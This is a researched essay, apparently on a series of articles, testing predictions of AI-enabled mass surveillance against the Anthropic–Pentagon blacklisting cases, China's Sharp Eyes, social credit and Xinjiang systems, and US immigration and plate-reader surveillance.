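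On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label officials had traditionally reserved for firms connected to foreign adversaries. Formal notices under two statutes followed in early March, and contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

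### Two statutes, two answers

Anthropic challenged one notice in California and the other in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a provisional ruling for the company in March and a final one on 27 August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" (Fortune, 2026) and had illegally punished it for criticising the Pentagon.

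The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government and in April refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against the prospect of courts managing military AI purchases during a war. On 25 September, they upheld the designation 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the two statutes differ.

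| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary who may commit sabotage or subversion | Any person who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No, it was enforcing its contract terms in good faith | Yes, it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks |
| Did the government retaliate against its speech? | Yes | No |

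The Washington majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant under the statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

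This reasoning is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI models will protect democracies by refusing to help with a coup. Developers have to train models to refuse, and the ruling makes that training a possible ground for excluding them from defence work. Developers should not be excluded over refusals that the Pentagon accepted in advance, because Judge Gregory Katsas wrote about functions that the department considers authorised and necessary. But the department would then decide which orders the models it uses could refuse.

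Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

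### Who decides what is lawful?

A better argument for the government than Trump's complaint about a "woke company" is that Congress and the courts decide what the US military may do, and voters can remove the politicians in charge, but nobody elected Amodei. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues the same for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military a critical system and keeping control over lawful uses of it.

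"Mass surveillance" also has no agreed definition, so a model could wrongly class an urgent search for a foreign agent as mass surveillance and fail when soldiers needed it. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms exclude battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would be much wider than the two Anthropic says it kept, and would make its software useless to many defence contractors. Michael may have been describing an earlier version of the terms.

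All this gives the Pentagon good reason to buy from another company, but it is a much weaker justification for Trump's order, which also covered agencies that have nothing to do with war. Lin said at a hearing in March that the government's actions did not seem "tailored to the stated national security concern".

### Surveillance without a warrant

Parnell was only partly right that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police normally need a warrant to search a house or tap a telephone. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended this protection to a week of phone company records showing a customer's location. But data brokers sell similar records from mobile apps, and some agencies argue that buying them is not a search. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden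 in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it could buy.

According to Tom's Hardware, Amodei objected that the government can, without a warrant, buy scattered information about an average American and use AI to combine it into a single profile.

In a hypothetical case, an agency buys phone locations, number-plate sightings from private cameras and shopping records, all without needing a judge's permission. An AI model then matches the three datasets and writes a page on every resident, covering where they worship, who stays overnight and which rallies they attend. Most people would call this mass surveillance, yet perhaps no step in it is legally a search. Such a project used to be impractical because there was too much data to analyze. If the combined file on each of 340 million US residents came to 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, a model could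 now read every file once for US$3.4 million, though buying the data would probably cost far more.

Amodei thinks the government could probably record all public conversations, such as those on street corners, without violating the Constitution. He may be too pessimistic. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had used planes to photograph most of the city in daylight. The court held that tracking people's movements from the photographs violated the Fourth Amendment, even though everything in them had happened in public. But the ruling binds federal courts in only five states, and it concerned images the police had commissioned, not data already on sale.

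The House of Representatives tried to close the gap in April 2024 by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate never passed it. The two Anthropic rulings concern how the Pentagon may treat a supplier, so they do not settle the matter either.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its systems for "all lawful purposes", and the contract language it first published tied the limits on surveillance to existing law. Critics pointed out that existing law leaves room for surveillance using purchased data. A few days later, OpenAI announced new wording under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially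 acquired personal data. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

On paper, these terms restrict the use of bought data more clearly than the law does. They also suggest that the Pentagon can accept a written limit from a supplier. It may have cared more about who appeared to be setting the limit, or about Anthropic's other exception, on weapons. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as a by-product of something else, and outsiders cannot easily check what happens on a classified network. The agreement also covers only the Pentagon, so it does not bind the FBI or the immigration authorities.

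### Demand without a system

The dispute only partly supports Amodei's third assumption, that some state would be willing to use AI for mass surveillance. A democratic government demanded a powerful model without a contractual ban on mass surveillance and punished a supplier that insisted on one. But the government denied wanting to carry out such surveillance, and a military might reject the ban only because it did not want a contractor to define its powers. The two court cases were about whether the Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic, and neither ruling found that the Pentagon had built a system to watch the American public.

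The episode is evidence of how long a company's refusal can hold a government back. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 11 September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. A government needs only one willing supplier. If four companies could do the work and each had an independent 70 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be only 24 percent. The civil-liberties law that Amodei called for in January would limit the government whichever company it bought from.

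## China's 2020 targets and the camera forecasts

Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worried about. China is also the country where claims about total surveillance that specify a date are easiest to check. The government set itself two large targets for 2020, market analysts forecast camera numbers for 2021 and 2022, and foreign journalists added predictions, all for dates that have now passed.

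### Four goals for the cameras

In May 2015 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, joined eight other bodies in issuing a guideline on public-security video. Xinhua's *China to fully cover key public areas with video surveillance by 2020* (2015) reported that cameras would fully cover roads and other key public areas, and that authorities would share the footage. The programme was named Sharp Eyes, after Mao Zedong's remark that the people have sharp eyes. The Nanjing Municipal Video Office's *Technical Guideline for Networking and Sharing Public Security Video* (2018) repeated the programme's four goals: coverage of the whole area, sharing across the whole network, availability at all times and control throughout.

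The national guideline defined these slogans more narrowly:

- Coverage meant cameras in 100 percent of "key public areas".
- Sharing meant connecting 100 percent of the cameras in those areas to a network.
- Availability meant that 98 percent of the cameras in key public areas, and 95 percent of those in key industries, would be in working order.
- Control meant that officials would not lose or leak sensitive footage. It had nothing to do with controlling the people in the footage.

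All four goals concern collecting and moving footage. The planners set no figure for how many passers-by software should recognise or how much footage anyone should examine.

Foreign reports often dropped the word "key". Fortune (2020) described Sharp Eyes as an attempt to cover 100 percent of Chinese public spaces. Radio Free Asia's *China Aims For Near-Total Surveillance, Including in People's Homes* (2018) predicted that by 2020 the network would watch urban residents even at home, through smart televisions and smartphones. Some of the exaggeration came from China itself, because the article cited the official *Legal Daily* for the claim that the five-year plan required facial recognition everywhere and completely unified national databases.

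### What full coverage meant locally

The Luhe District Video Office (2017), also in Nanjing, wanted cameras to film a pedestrian at least once in every ten minutes of walking in the main urban area, every twenty minutes in other urban areas, and every thirty minutes on the edge of the city. At 5 kilometres an hour, someone could walk about 830 metres, 1.7 kilometres or 2.5 kilometres between recordings, so a district could meet this standard and still have no footage of most of what happened on its pavements. According to Radio Free Asia, the authorities in Sichuan announced that they had installed more than 40,000 Sharp Eyes cameras in over 14,000 villages, or about three per village.

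Asia Times' *Beijing '100% covered' by web of surveillance cameras* (2015) reported that Beijing's police said their camera system already covered every corner of the capital. Four years later, the city's authorities were still trying to complete a platform that would let departments use each other's footage.

Sharing was slower elsewhere too. Police in Wuhai, a city in Inner Mongolia, had connected more than 7,000 important video feeds, or 85 percent, according to the Wuhai Public Security Bureau's *Self-Inspection Report on the Sharp Eyes Project* (2020). They may have connected the remaining 1,200 or so by December. But in November 2024 the Putuo District Government in Shanghai issued rules that still presented the four goals as aims, and it threatened to withhold project money from any office that had not connected all its public cameras. In 2026 another Shanghai district was still buying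 equipment to link its police video network to the local Sharp Eyes platform. Both are wealthy districts in a city with excellent infrastructure, so poorer counties are unlikely to have finished long before them.

The coverage target is harder to judge. According to an account from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, public reports do not show whether China reached 100 percent, but suggest that it got very close. Local officials chose the key areas and then reported on their own performance, so a more definite conclusion may not be possible.

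### 76,000 procurement notices

The best evidence of what officials tried to buy comes from *State of Surveillance* (2020), in which the online magazine ChinaFile examined some 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to mid-May 2020. Beraja and colleagues used similar contracts to study facial recognition and protest. Procurement notices are good evidence of what officials wanted, weaker evidence of what contractors installed, and very little evidence of whether the equipment worked.

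Authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of China's total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. Contracts from 2016 to 2020 that mentioned Sharp Eyes came to more than 14 billion renminbi (US$2.1 billion). That is about US$1.50 per resident over more than four years, compared with the US$140 a year that Bostrom suggested for his freedom tags. The total leaves out other surveillance programmes and any contracts that ChinaFile did not find, so actual spending was higher, but it would have to be several hundred times higher to match Bostrom's figure.

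Facial recognition spread quickly from a very low base. The phrase "human face" appeared in one awarded contract in 2009 and in about 470 in 2019. Most new cameras were still not designed for facial recognition. When Chongxin county in Gansu province wanted nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as compatible with the technology, three for the bus station and two for a temple that attracts tourists. Police can run the software on footage from any sufficiently sharp camera, so the number of cameras listed as compatible understates how widely police could use it.

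Some proposals went well beyond recognising faces. Police in a district of Harbin sought software that would combine phone data, train tickets, hotel stays and bank transfers to predict who might become a terrorist. Two counties in Gansu described a system that would give every person on camera a daily score, based on signs such as entering the area for the first time or arriving and not leaving. These proposals described what officials wanted, and vendors had a strong incentive to promise more than they could deliver.

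The awarded contracts, about 22,000 in all, were also spread across more than 8,500 state and party bodies, an average of fewer than three each. ChinaFile found no single database that held all the country's surveillance data, and a tracking system could lose a person who crossed a county line. Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warned against reading this as chaos, because the projects run for decades and companies were agreeing on technical standards. She was right that the fragmentation seen in 2020 would not necessarily last, though the Shanghai documents suggest that integration has been slow.

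Outsiders can learn little about the cameras' results, as the arrest of Xu Zhiyong shows. Xu, a civil-rights lawyer, hid from the police for nearly two months and stopped using a mobile phone, but sometimes went out to eat and exercise. Police caught him in February 2020. Cameras or an informer may have led them to him, but nobody outside the investigation can tell which.

### Neighbours at the screens

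According to the South China Morning Post, when a man set fire to a pile of rubbish in Anxi, a village in Sichuan, a voice over a loudspeaker called his name and ordered him to put it out, and he did. A camera had shown him on one of 16 screens in the village security room. The system went through all four stages within moments, but it depended on somebody watching the screens. The village also sends the pictures to residents' phones and some televisions.

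Sharp Eyes began in Pingyi, a county in Shandong with a million residents and about 300 police officers. By 2016 the county had more than 28,500 cameras, or 95 for each officer. Residents could watch the feeds at home through a television box and press a button to call the police. In CSET's account, one resident reported a collapsed manhole cover and another suspected a pyramid-selling scheme nearby. Home viewing spreads the work of monitoring among many people at little cost, though the volunteers mostly notice things that would interest a neighbour.

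Paid staff also do much of the monitoring. China divides its towns into grids, and a worker in each grid reports on the residents. Guangzhou's former mayor said that one worker could get to know 200 families within six months. At about 2.6 people per household, covering 1.4 billion people this way would take 2.7 million workers, slightly more than the 2.3 million watchers that the KGB's ratio implies. Just Tech lists many other jobs, such as monitoring migrants, public opinion or people released from prison.

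The equipment also limits how much video can be followed live. The tender from the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's branch in Changning, the district that was still connecting its cameras, describes a video system that can register a million feeds but transmit only 3,000 at once. A second system, on the police's internal network, accepts up to 100,000 standard devices but can deliver only 750 high-definition streams at a time, or 0.75 percent. Software inside the cameras or on other servers may analyse more video than this, but the internal system could not deliver all its possible feeds live at once.

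### From 200 million cameras to 2.76 billion

IHS Markit, a market-research company, forecast in 2019 that the world would have more than one billion surveillance cameras by 2021. Security Today's *Study* (2019) reported the company's estimate that 770 million were already in place, about 54 percent of them (416 million) in China. According to *Surveillance Cameras*, a February 2020 blog post, the company forecast over 560 million cameras in China by 2021. International Data Corporation (IDC), a rival firm, forecast 2.76 billion cameras in China by 2022, about two for every resident. CSET's account gives a figure of more than 200 million public and private cameras.

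These numbers cannot all be counts of the same thing. IHS Markit counted "professionally installed" cameras, according to Biometric Update, which would exclude those that people install in their own homes. A firm that included every networked device with a lens would get a much larger total. IHS Markit has tracked annual shipments since 2004, according to its *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report 2019* (2019). To estimate the number of cameras in use from shipments, an analyst has to assume how long a camera lasts. At 100 million installations a year, 500 million cameras would be in use if each lasted five years, and 800 million if each lasted eight. Cameras do wear out, and a Guangxi Government Procurement tender for Beihai's police camera network, covering some 3,560 monitoring points, includes removing 168 scrapped poles with the equipment still attached.

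Nobody has counted the world's cameras since, so it is unclear whether the total reached one billion by the forecast date. Slashdot's *How China's Expanding Surveillance Allows the State to Tighten Its Grip*, a summary of 2022 New York Times reporting, mentions estimates that China has more than half of the world's one billion cameras. These estimates match IHS Markit's forecast so closely that they may simply repeat it, in which case they cannot confirm it.

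A national total is also a poor measure of what the police can see. In the table, the local figures cover cameras that belong to the authorities or feed their systems, while the last row covers all professionally installed cameras.

| Place | Cameras | Residents per camera | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pingyi county, Shandong | 28,500 | 35 | Operating by 2016 |
| Shawan county, Xinjiang | 484 | 410 | Operating in 2017 |
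| Shawan county, Xinjiang | 4,791 | 42 | Proposed in 2017 |
| Xiqiao, Guangdong | 1,400 | 210 | Procured by 2019 |
| Beijing's sharing platform | 200,000 | 110 | Proposed in 2019 |
| All of China, 2021 | 560 million | 2.5 | Forecast |

At the national density in the last row, Xiqiao, a town of 300,000, would have about 120,000 cameras, nearly a hundred times as many as its officials planned to buy. Most of China's cameras must therefore belong to shops, companies and landlords. Police can ask for the recordings, and some local authorities have bought platforms that collect private feeds automatically, but they can't watch a private camera live until it is connected.

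The gap between China and the United States is smaller per person than in total cameras. By the blog post's 2018 figures, China had one camera for every 4.1 people and the United States had one for every 4.6. The gap widens in the forecasts for 2021, to about one for every 2.5 people in China and one for every 3.9 in the United States. The countries differ more in who can use the cameras, since American police mostly have to ask private owners for footage after a crime.

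### The missing score

The other target for 2020 came from the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. The council wanted to make people and organisations more trustworthy, and it listed food-safety scandals, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic misconduct among the problems. By 2020 it planned to have "basically" established fundamental laws and standards, a credit-record system covering the whole of society, supervision of the credit industry, and working mechanisms to reward people who keep trust and punish those who break it. China Daily (2014) added that officials would use identity-card numbers to share records between sectors.

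These objectives do not include a score for each citizen. Much of the outline concerns businesses, and the State Council called honesty in government the crux of the system and ordered a file on the honesty of every civil servant. Yet by 2017 foreign media were describing a national "trust score". Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), drawing on an article in Wired UK, wrote that China planned to launch a system in 2020 to rate its citizens' trustworthiness.

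Commentators had combined several real systems. Some cities ran pilot schemes that gave residents points. In Rongcheng, Shandong, for example, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose them. Ant Financial, a private company, offered a score called Sesame Credit. China's courts had a national blacklist of people who failed to obey judgments, mostly by not paying debts, and could stop them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. The blacklist had the harshest national consequences, but it recorded a court's finding in a particular case rather than anyone's general behaviour.

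Local governments had been adding their own penalties to the social credit system, and at the end of 2020 the central government was reining it in. Pekingnology's *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse* translates the record of a State Council meeting that called for penalties to be lawful, moderate and limited to published lists. Formal opinions followed on 18 December. China Justice Observer summarises their first principle as strict compliance with laws and regulations in recording and punishing dishonest behaviour. In 2021, researchers at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, still found the system highly fragmented and aimed mainly at companies. China had no general social credit law by the 2020 deadline, and the government published a draft for comment in November 2022.

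Social credit also needs very little of the technology people associate with it, and it doesn't need AI to interpret people's lives. An identity number links the record to a person, a judge or an inspector decides what the person did wrong, and a booking system blocks the ticket purchase. The Gansu police scores were closer to what foreign readers imagined, but they were a local proposal outside the social credit outline.

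### Eleven claims, stage by stage

| Claim | Made by | Due | Stage | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras cover all key public areas | Chinese government | 2020 | Collection | Unmeasurable: local officials defined the areas |
| All cameras there are on a network | Chinese government | 2020 | Collection | Partly met: 85 percent of key feeds in Wuhai |
| 98 percent of cameras in key areas work | Chinese government | 2020 | Collection | Unmeasurable: no independent inspection |
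| No sensitive footage leaks | Chinese government | 2020 | Collection | Unmeasurable: many leaks stay secret |
| Televisions and phones watch city residents at home | Radio Free Asia | 2020 | Collection | Missed: no evidence of a general system |
| One billion cameras worldwide | IHS Markit | 2021 | Collection | Unmeasurable, but plausible |
| 2.76 billion cameras in China | IDC | 2022 | Collection | Unmeasurable: the definition is unclear |
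| Facial recognition everywhere, with unified databases | *Legal Daily* | 2020 | Identification | Missed |
| Credit records cover all of society | State Council | 2020 | Identification | Partly met: many records, poorly connected |
| Every citizen has a trust score | Foreign media | 2020 | Interpretation | Missed |
| Rewards and punishments work nationwide | State Council | 2020 | Intervention | Partly met: a national court blacklist, uneven local rules |

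Seven of the eleven claims are about collecting data, and the only one about interpreting it came from foreign journalists. A government could have met every official target in the table and still been far from near-total surveillance.

During the pandemic, some people told reporters that officials had put cameras outside their flats, or even inside them, to enforce quarantine. The prediction about homes still needs qualifying, because national rules on video have since moved toward protecting privacy, at least on paper. The State Council's *Regulation on the Management of Public Security Video Image Information Systems* (2025), in force since 1 April 2025, lists privacy among its purposes and forbids cameras in places such as hotel bedrooms, dormitories and changing rooms.

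### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, a region in north-western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, has come closest so far to near-total surveillance. From about 2016, its police ran the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathers data on residents and flags people for officers to investigate. According to CSET, security bureaus there created it by adapting programmes such as Sharp Eyes. The platform was in use across the region, unlike the predictive software that police in Harbin hoped to buy.

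Its data came from cameras, from devices that pick up identifying signals from phones, and from the places where residents had to show an identity card, such as checkpoints, hotels and petrol stations. Police could scan a code on a front door to see who lived there. Of the 70 facial-recognition cameras proposed for Shawan county in 2017, 50 were for mosques.

In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the phone app that officers used with the platform, after experts reverse-engineered it. Officers entered details such as a person's height, blood type and political affiliation. The app's designers had marked 36 types of people for special attention and listed 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. The platform could also alert police when someone drove a car registered to another person or used an unusual amount of electricity. An officer then had to visit the person,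 ask for an explanation and record whether it was convincing. New household appliances were an acceptable explanation for high electricity use.

Most of these rules are simple enough for a clerk with the right records to apply. The state made up for crude interpretation with a lot of labour. Researchers counted advertisements for about 100,000 new police and security posts in Xinjiang in the year from August 2016, or one for every 240 residents, not including existing officers. The authorities also sent officials to stay in Muslim families' homes, where they could hear conversations that no camera recorded.

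In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, home to roughly 10 million people, according to an internal police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and arrested another 706. About two thirds of the flags led to detention within days. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and found that the platform had flagged the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

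By the standards of ordinary policing these were false positives on a huge scale, but the authorities in Xinjiang evidently did not see them that way. They chose the low threshold in Anastasopoulos and Lian's dilemma, and had enough camps and guards to hold the many people it flagged. A state willing to detain most of the people it flags does not have to find the real plotters among them. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity.

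Even in Xinjiang, surveillance was not total. The platform tracked people through checkpoints and purchases, but it relied on visitors to report what people said at home. The anthropologist Darren Byler told ChinaFile that rumours led residents to overestimate the system. It also needed so much labour that the state may not have wanted to maintain all of it. Associated Press reporters who visited in 2021 found that many of the visible controls had gone, though people were still afraid. ChinaFile found the same kinds of cameras and databases elsewhere in China, but no other province combined them with so many checkpoints or treated a whole ethnic group as suspect.

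### Language models for the police

Language models could replace some of that labour. By 2022 Chinese police already had software that combined different kinds of records. *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) analysed over 100,000 bidding documents and found that phone-tracking devices were everywhere. The Slashdot summary adds that police were using a product that showed a person's movements, clothing, vehicles and social connections. This kind of software connects records but does not read what people write to each other.

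At the earlier price of about US$1.50 per person per year, a model could read everything that 1.4 billion people say and write for roughly US$2.1 billion a year, about the total value of the Sharp Eyes contracts that ChinaFile found over more than four years. Collecting speech would still require microphones, but WeChat, the main Chinese messaging service, does not encrypt messages end to end, so its operator can read them and the state can demand them. China has largely solved the problems of collecting text and identifying who wrote it, which makes it the most likely place for a government to try mass interpretation.

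The evidence that it has done so is thinner than the arithmetic might suggest:

- **Proposed:** In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to give warning of Uyghurs thought to be high-risk. Others wanted help with tools for scanning social media. The requests show what somebody wanted to build, and OpenAI could not confirm that any agency used the results.
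- **Built, but with uncertain use:** OpenAI had reported in February 2025 that a group of accounts used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for finding posts about protests in Western countries. The developers claimed that they sent its reports to the Chinese authorities. The tool itself appeared to run on openly available models, so banning the accounts would not have switched it off.
- **Built, with an unknown operator:** In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of some 133,000 texts for a language model that looks for politically sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Its most recent entries dated from December 2024.
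- **Operating:** A court in Shenzhen introduced a language model to help judges process cases in 2024. Many local governments, and some police forces, announced in 2025 that they had installed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The uses they described included drafting documents and searching case files.

In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute summarized much of this, describing AI tools in Chinese policing, courts, prisons and online censorship, and efforts to monitor public opinion in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Machine interpretation is probably most advanced in censorship. Platforms must check enormous numbers of posts, they already hold the text, and wrongly deleting a post does them little harm. Using a model to pick out future protesters from private messages is much harder, because protesters are rare and even a small error rate would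 flag many other people.

None of this shows a Chinese agency using a language model to read most people's private messages. Such a system could exist without outsiders knowing, because unlike a camera network it would need no visible equipment and few contractors. Documents like those used to check Sharp Eyes may also be harder to find in future. ChinaFile suspected in 2020 that officials had removed surveillance notices about Xinjiang from the national procurement website, or had never posted them.

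## The scenarios' assumptions against deployment outside China

Chinese officials face no independent courts or competitive elections, so their record is little guide to how surveillance grows where judges and voters can interfere. The published cases depend on up to six assumptions, most of which can be tested against police systems in the United States, Britain and Russia. In the table, an assumption that a case depends on is "stated" if the author says the case depends on it and "unstated" if the author takes it for granted.

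| Case | Sensors reach almost everyone | Agencies join their records | AI interprets them cheaply | Errors are tolerable | Operators obey | Law and politics do not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's panopticon | Stated | Unstated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Permanent rule (Finnveden and co-authors) | Not needed | Not needed | Stated | Unstated | Stated | Stated |
| Schneier's mass spying | Stated | Unstated | Stated | Stated | Unstated | Stated |
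| Ellison's cameras | Stated | Unstated | Stated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Ball's protest | Not needed | Stated | Stated | Unstated | Unstated | Stated |
| AI-enabled coups (Davidson and colleagues) | Not needed | Unstated | Stated | Unstated | Stated | Stated |
| Loss of Control ending (Özcan and colleagues) | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Not needed | Stated |
| Amodei's list of dissidents | Stated | Stated | Stated | Unstated | Stated | Stated |
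| China's 2020 video target | Stated, for key areas | Stated | Not needed | Not needed | Unstated | Unstated |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. In Amodei's scenario, for example, the AI breaks into computer systems, so agencies don't have to share anything willingly, but the result is the same joined record. The table leaves out Caplan, who thought surveillance made little difference, and *AI 2027*, which describes no monitoring of the public.

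Seven of the nine cases state that AI will interpret records cheaply. Only three discuss joining records and only two discuss errors, though these have caused much of the trouble in real systems.

### American immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people for the US Department of Homeland Security. In autumn 2025 it signed a US$2.3 million contract with Penlink, a Nebraska company, for two tools, Tangles and Webloc. Flatwater Free Press' *This Nebraska company is supplying ICE with surveillance tech* describes how Tangles gathers material about people from across the internet and Webloc lets an agent track a particular phone's movements without a warrant.

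Webloc's data come from mobile apps and online advertising. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reports in *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) that the system monitors hundreds of millions of people around the world. The data identify phones, not their owners, but where a phone spends every night usually reveals who owns it. Bostrom imagined a state handing out freedom tags. Advertisers had already built something similar for location, though not for sound or pictures, and ICE only had to buy access.

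Names and addresses come from another system, ELITE, an app that Palantir built for ICE. It shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a confidence score for the information. La Opinión's *ICE rastrea a inmigrantes con ELITE, la app de Palantir* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Intercept, reports that ELITE's user guide lists about a dozen sources, including criminal records, immigration files and court judgments, and that some of these sources cover US citizens. ELITE automates identification and a small part of interpretation. Estimating where someone lives is far easier than working out what they are planning, and an agent can check an address by going there.

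Officers still have to go to people's homes in person. ICE hired more than 12,000 people in a rushed recruitment campaign, and officials told The Intercept that some of the new hires could use ELITE before their background checks were finished.

### Ninety-nine million voters

Combining records has been harder than buying them. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, holds the addresses of millions of immigrants and citizens. In December 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed health officials to give ICE a few details about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that health officials sent ICE a file on millions of people in January, and that ICE passed it on to Palantir. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May.

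Health officials then sent ICE the same file again by mistake. Attack of the Fanboy's *ICE was ordered to delete Medicaid data on millions of people* quotes ICE's declaration to the court and reports that staff deleted the resent file, then found a day later that six users still had copies of the January file. The official who signed the declaration would not promise that the search had found every version. Palantir says it has purged the data. The file moved easily between agencies, but ICE could not keep track of it afterwards, which is bad for privacy and also a poor basis for a system meant to know where everyone is.

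ICE's internal records on voters, released in October 2026, illustrate the analysis bottleneck. Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* reports that by late May ICE investigators had received about 99 million voter records, 50.6 million of them from the Justice Department. They had also selected 26,563 records from the citizenship agency for closer screening. By 1 June they had processed 2,290 of these, or 8.6 percent, and sent 1,586 leads to field offices. The backlog may have come from a staff shortage, awkward software or other priorities, but ICE's tools did not make interpretation instant.

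It is also unclear whether the voter files were entered into ELITE. An internal report from July listed six states' data as "pending Palantir entry into ELITE", according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Palantir says voter rolls have never been part of ELITE.

Two rulings by another judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, went further than Chhabria's pause. In June she ruled against an expanded version of SAVE, a federal tool for checking citizenship. By then at least 25 states had run their voter lists through it, and AP's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026) reports that they scanned at least 67 million registrations. Sooknanan found that Congress had forbidden this kind of centralised file, and that the agencies had filled it with citizenship data they knew to be unreliable. On 9 October she also struck down the Justice Department's programme for collecting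 state voter rolls.

The closest case to Ball's scenario occurred in Maine in January 2026, when a federal agent created records on eight people who were watching immigration arrests, so that other officers could look them up in later encounters. In March, border officers subjected one of the eight, Carlyn Williams, to extra screening as she drove back from Canada, and the government has acknowledged that the agent's entry led to the stop. Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* also reports that in June ICE gave Palantir an order worth about US$45.8 million to combine ICE's case files and analysis tools on one platform, with links to the border agency and the FBI.

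A human agent decided that Williams was suspicious, which required no AI, and a shared database made that judgement available to others. The plaintiffs say that agents also ran facial-recognition searches on the observers, which would have helped identify them but not decide whether they were suspicious.

### Flock's licence-plate readers

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, makes cameras that photograph the backs of passing vehicles and software that reads the plates. Police can search the records for a car's past movements or receive an alert when a wanted car drives by. Townhall's *Cities are Giving Up on Flock Safety Cameras* (2026) cites a figure of over 80,000 cameras. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six police, welfare and military systems, reports that the cameras are in more than 6,000 cities.

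Volunteers and researchers have mapped 143,356 plate readers from all manufacturers in the United States, according to *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* (Chemello, 2026). The country has about 4.2 million miles of public road, so that is one reader for every 29 miles. Most trips down side streets go unrecorded, but police put the cameras at busy junctions, and someone who drives to work will pass the same ones every day.

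The software collects data and identifies cars without human help, but people do most of the remaining work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, studied logs of more than 12 million searches by some 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. That is roughly ten searches per agency per day, each started by a person. More than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

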